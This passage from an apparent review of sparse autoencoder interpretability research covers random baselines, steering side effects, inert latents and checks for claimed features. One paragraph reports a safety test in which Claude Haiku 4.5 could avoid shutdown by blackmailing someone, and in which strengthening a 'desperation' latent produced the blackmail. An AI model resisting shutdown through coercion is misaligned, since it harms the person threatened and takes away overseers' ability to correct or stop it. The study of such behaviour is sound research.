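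Trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens, which is zero for a latent that responds to one token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. The entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, as expected if features become more abstract, while latents in random networks kept responding to one or a few tokens. Training therefore has an effect that the average description score does not measure.

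### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when each latent is active are random, so only the thresholds and the dictionary learn.
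- Soft-frozen decoder: the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
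| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

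Descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper concludes that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder scores best on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scores best on editing. Across two models and several layers, full training did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, but its advantage was small.

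Each baseline also leaves part of the autoencoder free to learn. The soft-frozen autoencoder's encoder is trained as usual, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what a description tries to capture. The dictionary can also learn to some extent, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Raising the minimum similarity to the random direction to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a real feature to about 0.3. With this change, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

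Some of the editing results are uninformative. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change where the model places Paris but preserves every other fact. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. The comparison on layer 12 of Gemma, shown in the table, is more informative because the trained autoencoder scored well above 0.5.

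Korznikov and colleagues also tested fully trained autoencoders on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and the autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one.

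Good average scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found a network's own features. But the baselines don't show that any particular latent is spurious. When Bricken and colleagues removed their latent for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic, which a random network can't predict in the first place. The editing test is less specific than removing a single latent. It swaps a learned set of latents, and a large set can pass even if no latent in it is a feature on its own, so researchers also need to change latents one at a time.

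### Steering four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a latent that detects one concept also changes only that concept. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They trained autoencoders on data with increasing correlations between two values, such as "positive" and "science".

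Linear probes scored well on the mean correlation coefficient until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.5. Beyond that, most methods, including probes, got worse at telling the concepts apart. In theory, a few examples in which two concepts differ are enough to separate them, but this evidently didn't hold in practice.

The DCI scores for disentanglement and informativeness were high for every type of autoencoder, so most latents tracked a single concept and together they held information about all four. Completeness was low because detecting each concept took many latents. Probes kept improving noticeably until they could use at least ten latents.

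These scores suggest that steering one latent should change one concept. To check, the researchers found the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in every value. Two ratios summarize the results:

selectivity = change in the target ÷ total change in the values of other concepts

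independence = change in the target from its own latent ÷ total change in the target from other concepts' latents

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia 70M | Independence, Gemma 2 2B | Selectivity, Pythia 70M | Selectivity, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
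| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

These averages are low. If the target is "positive", the other three concepts have eight values between them, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that each of those values moved, on average, about 40% as far as the target. A few latents did much better, with a selectivity of up to 2.74. Correlated training data can't be the main cause of the low averages, since autoencoders trained with a correlation of 0.1 did no better than those trained with 0.9. The network hadn't merged the concepts either, because probes could detect each one without picking up the others.

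The effect of steering with two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This sum predicted the actual changes with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues call such latents disjoint, meaning that they act on non-overlapping parts of the activation.

Disjoint latents need not be independent. Suppose one latent raises the score for "positive" by 2 and the score for "science" by 1, while another raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 0.5. Using both raises "positive" by 2.5 and "science" by 4, which is the sum of their individual effects, but each latent still changes both concepts. This can happen when two latents have perpendicular directions but later layers use both directions to compute each concept. Researchers therefore can't conclude from perpendicular directions that each latent affects a different concept.

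The sentences are much simpler than ordinary text, and probes measure the model's written output only indirectly. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports anecdotally that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the generated text. The low completeness scores also suggest that a single latent may not be enough to control a concept properly.

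### Latents that change nothing

Other latents track a property closely but have no visible effect when researchers change them. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, so after an operator with three operands, the network has to produce three more expressions. One latent was active exactly when one expression was still missing.

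The researchers set this latent to zero, to its highest value and to the negative of that value. The network still always produced the right number of expressions, such as four when four were missing. It may well keep a count, but this latent did not control it. The researchers did the same with a latent for adjectives in a second network, trained on a simple version of English. This hardly changed the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives or the share of grammatical sentences. Adding a training term that rewards causal effects often produced latents that did affect the output.

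Removing many related latents together doesn't always change a network's behaviour selectively. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) removed a family of 194 related latents from a model that estimates directions and found no selective effect on those estimates.

Sometimes a latent has no effect because it is never active when its supposed feature is present. Bal calls such latents causally inert in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). Bal trained TopK autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. In an autoencoder with four latents active per input, every match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two of the 22 matched latents were inert. In a worse autoencoder with 13 active per input, 17 of the 22 were inert.

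The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 standard, but only one of those 17 latents had passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over random variation, 18 features in the worse autoencoder passed, and three of their latents (17%) were inert. In the better autoencoder, two of the 22 matches were again inert.

Those two matches had cosine similarities above 0.999. In each case, the toy network had stored two features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for both. Because latents can't be negative, this latent was active for the first feature and never for the second. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted both features as recovered. The latent couldn't be used to detect the second feature, but it worked well for steering towards it, because forcing the latent to a negative value produced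 that feature with little effect on the rest.

Bal also checked 83 concepts in a public GPT-2 autoencoder. Only seven had a match with a similarity of at least 0.5. One of the seven was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A probe can also miss latents that have an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the change a probe predicted from removing a latent with the measured change. The probe often predicted almost no change when there was one, nearly always because it read only the last token and the latent was active on earlier tokens.

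### Two latents for "green"

Whether a latent has an effect can depend on the question. In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents that responded to "green" and directly promoted words for green. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing.

The researchers found the difference by looking at which later latents each one influenced, counting only connections between latents that tend to be active together. The latent that changed the answer was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to latents for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and it affected the model's answers on that task. When the researchers suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

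They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group, where a score of 0 means always ranking the right one first and 0.5 means guessing. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent. Adding the words that each latent promotes improved this to 0.446, and adding the connections as well improved it to 0.355, which is still not accurate enough to replace the experiment. They chose the groups to contain look-alikes, so the results don't show how common look-alikes are.

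The same issue arose in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Several latents seemed to represent desperation, but only one made the model blackmail the person when strengthened. That latent's connections suggested a role in acting on desperation, while the others' connections suggested a role in talking about it.

### Detecting and producing

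Defenders of autoencoders reply that many of these failures come from choosing the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that influence the model's output. To score a latent on both roles, they apply the model's output weights directly to its dictionary direction and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes.

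In Gemma 2, latents in early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in late layers mostly had high output scores. Few latents scored high on both. One latent responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strengthening it did nothing at first and eventually made the model repeat "school". A latent for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

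Arad and colleagues tested filtering on AxBench, Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered scores with Wu and colleagues' results of 0.19 and 0.14. Their unfiltered scores were already higher than those results, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, and they remain well below the score for prompting, which was about 1.07.

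The distinction between detecting and producing also applies to directions found without autoencoders. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The direction that best separated the two outcomes had a steering score of 0.156, while the average of four probes had a score of 0.530. *Representation Without Control* (2026) could read a variable about earlier gains and losses from a Gemma model but could not use it to steer the model's decisions.

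*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found directions that distinguish languages and also reliably change the language in which several models write. Removing such a direction did not completely erase the language, so the direction was probably only part of the model's representation of that language.

Researchers still often choose latents for steering based on what activates them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse autoencoders as development tools, describes two common methods: comparing how strongly latents activate on contrasting examples, and searching automatically generated descriptions of the latents.

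A poor choice of latents can explain why a good detector steers badly. It can't explain why steering affected unrelated concepts in the four-concept experiment, because Mueller and colleagues had already chosen latents by their estimated effect on the final layer. The output score also misses latents that act through other latents without promoting a word themselves. This may be why most latents in Gemma's middle layers scored low on both roles.

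### Interventions outside the normal range

Another reply is that steering can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even swapping single coordinates eventually produces such states for most arrangements of activations.

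Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Now suppose a later neuron computes

ReLU(x + y − 1.5)

Inside the disc, x + y is never more than 1.41, so the neuron is always off. At (1, 1) its value is 0.5, so the intervention switches on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. If that neuron happens to produce the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a false hypothesis. The intervention would be harmless if the neuron's output had no effect on later layers.

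Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including autoencoder reconstructions, shift activations away from natural ones. They reduced the shift in distributed alignment search, without losing accuracy, by adding a training term that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. For concepts that lie along a curve, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) keeps activations on the curve by steering along it instead of in a straight line.

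This objection applies to the experiment with four concepts, which set latents to five times their normal maximum, so some of the side effects may come from the strength of the intervention. It is less convincing for the artificial languages, where setting a latent to zero or to its highest observed value had no effect. The latent takes both of those values on ordinary inputs. The objection also weakens successful steering results, since they may depend on states the network never normally enters.

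Researchers can test whether an intervention changes behaviour only because it disrupts the network generally. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far its interventions moved Gemma 3's activations compared with the natural differences between inputs, then repeated the interventions at a neighbouring token. The activations moved about as far at both tokens, but the effect on the model's stated confidence was very different, so general disruption can't explain the result.

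### Checks for a claimed feature

The evidence needed depends on what researchers claim about a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations at one layer predict refusals, researchers may claim only that they can read refusal from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request. They need still stronger evidence to say what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it accepted.

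The experiments suggest six checks:

1. Compare the scores with those from a network with random weights and from partly random autoencoders, using several seeds.
2. Confirm that the latent is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent, using varied texts and every token.
3. Remove the latent, and compare the effect on the expected output with the effect on other outputs and with the effect of removing equally active latents.
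4. Steer with the latent, and measure unrelated concepts and the quality of the text as well as the target. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one setting seemed to steer with a score of 0.276, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetitive loops.
5. Measure how far the intervention moves activations from their normal range, and repeat it somewhere it should have no effect.
6. Repeat the intervention on new kinds of prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a latent can play a consistent role without always promoting the same words, so researchers should compare the overall pattern of its effects.

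A feature used for monitoring mainly needs to pass the check on when it is active, using texts like those it will monitor. A feature used for steering needs to pass the checks on side effects and new prompts, but it can be a poor detector. All six checks are required only for the claim that the network itself computes with the feature.
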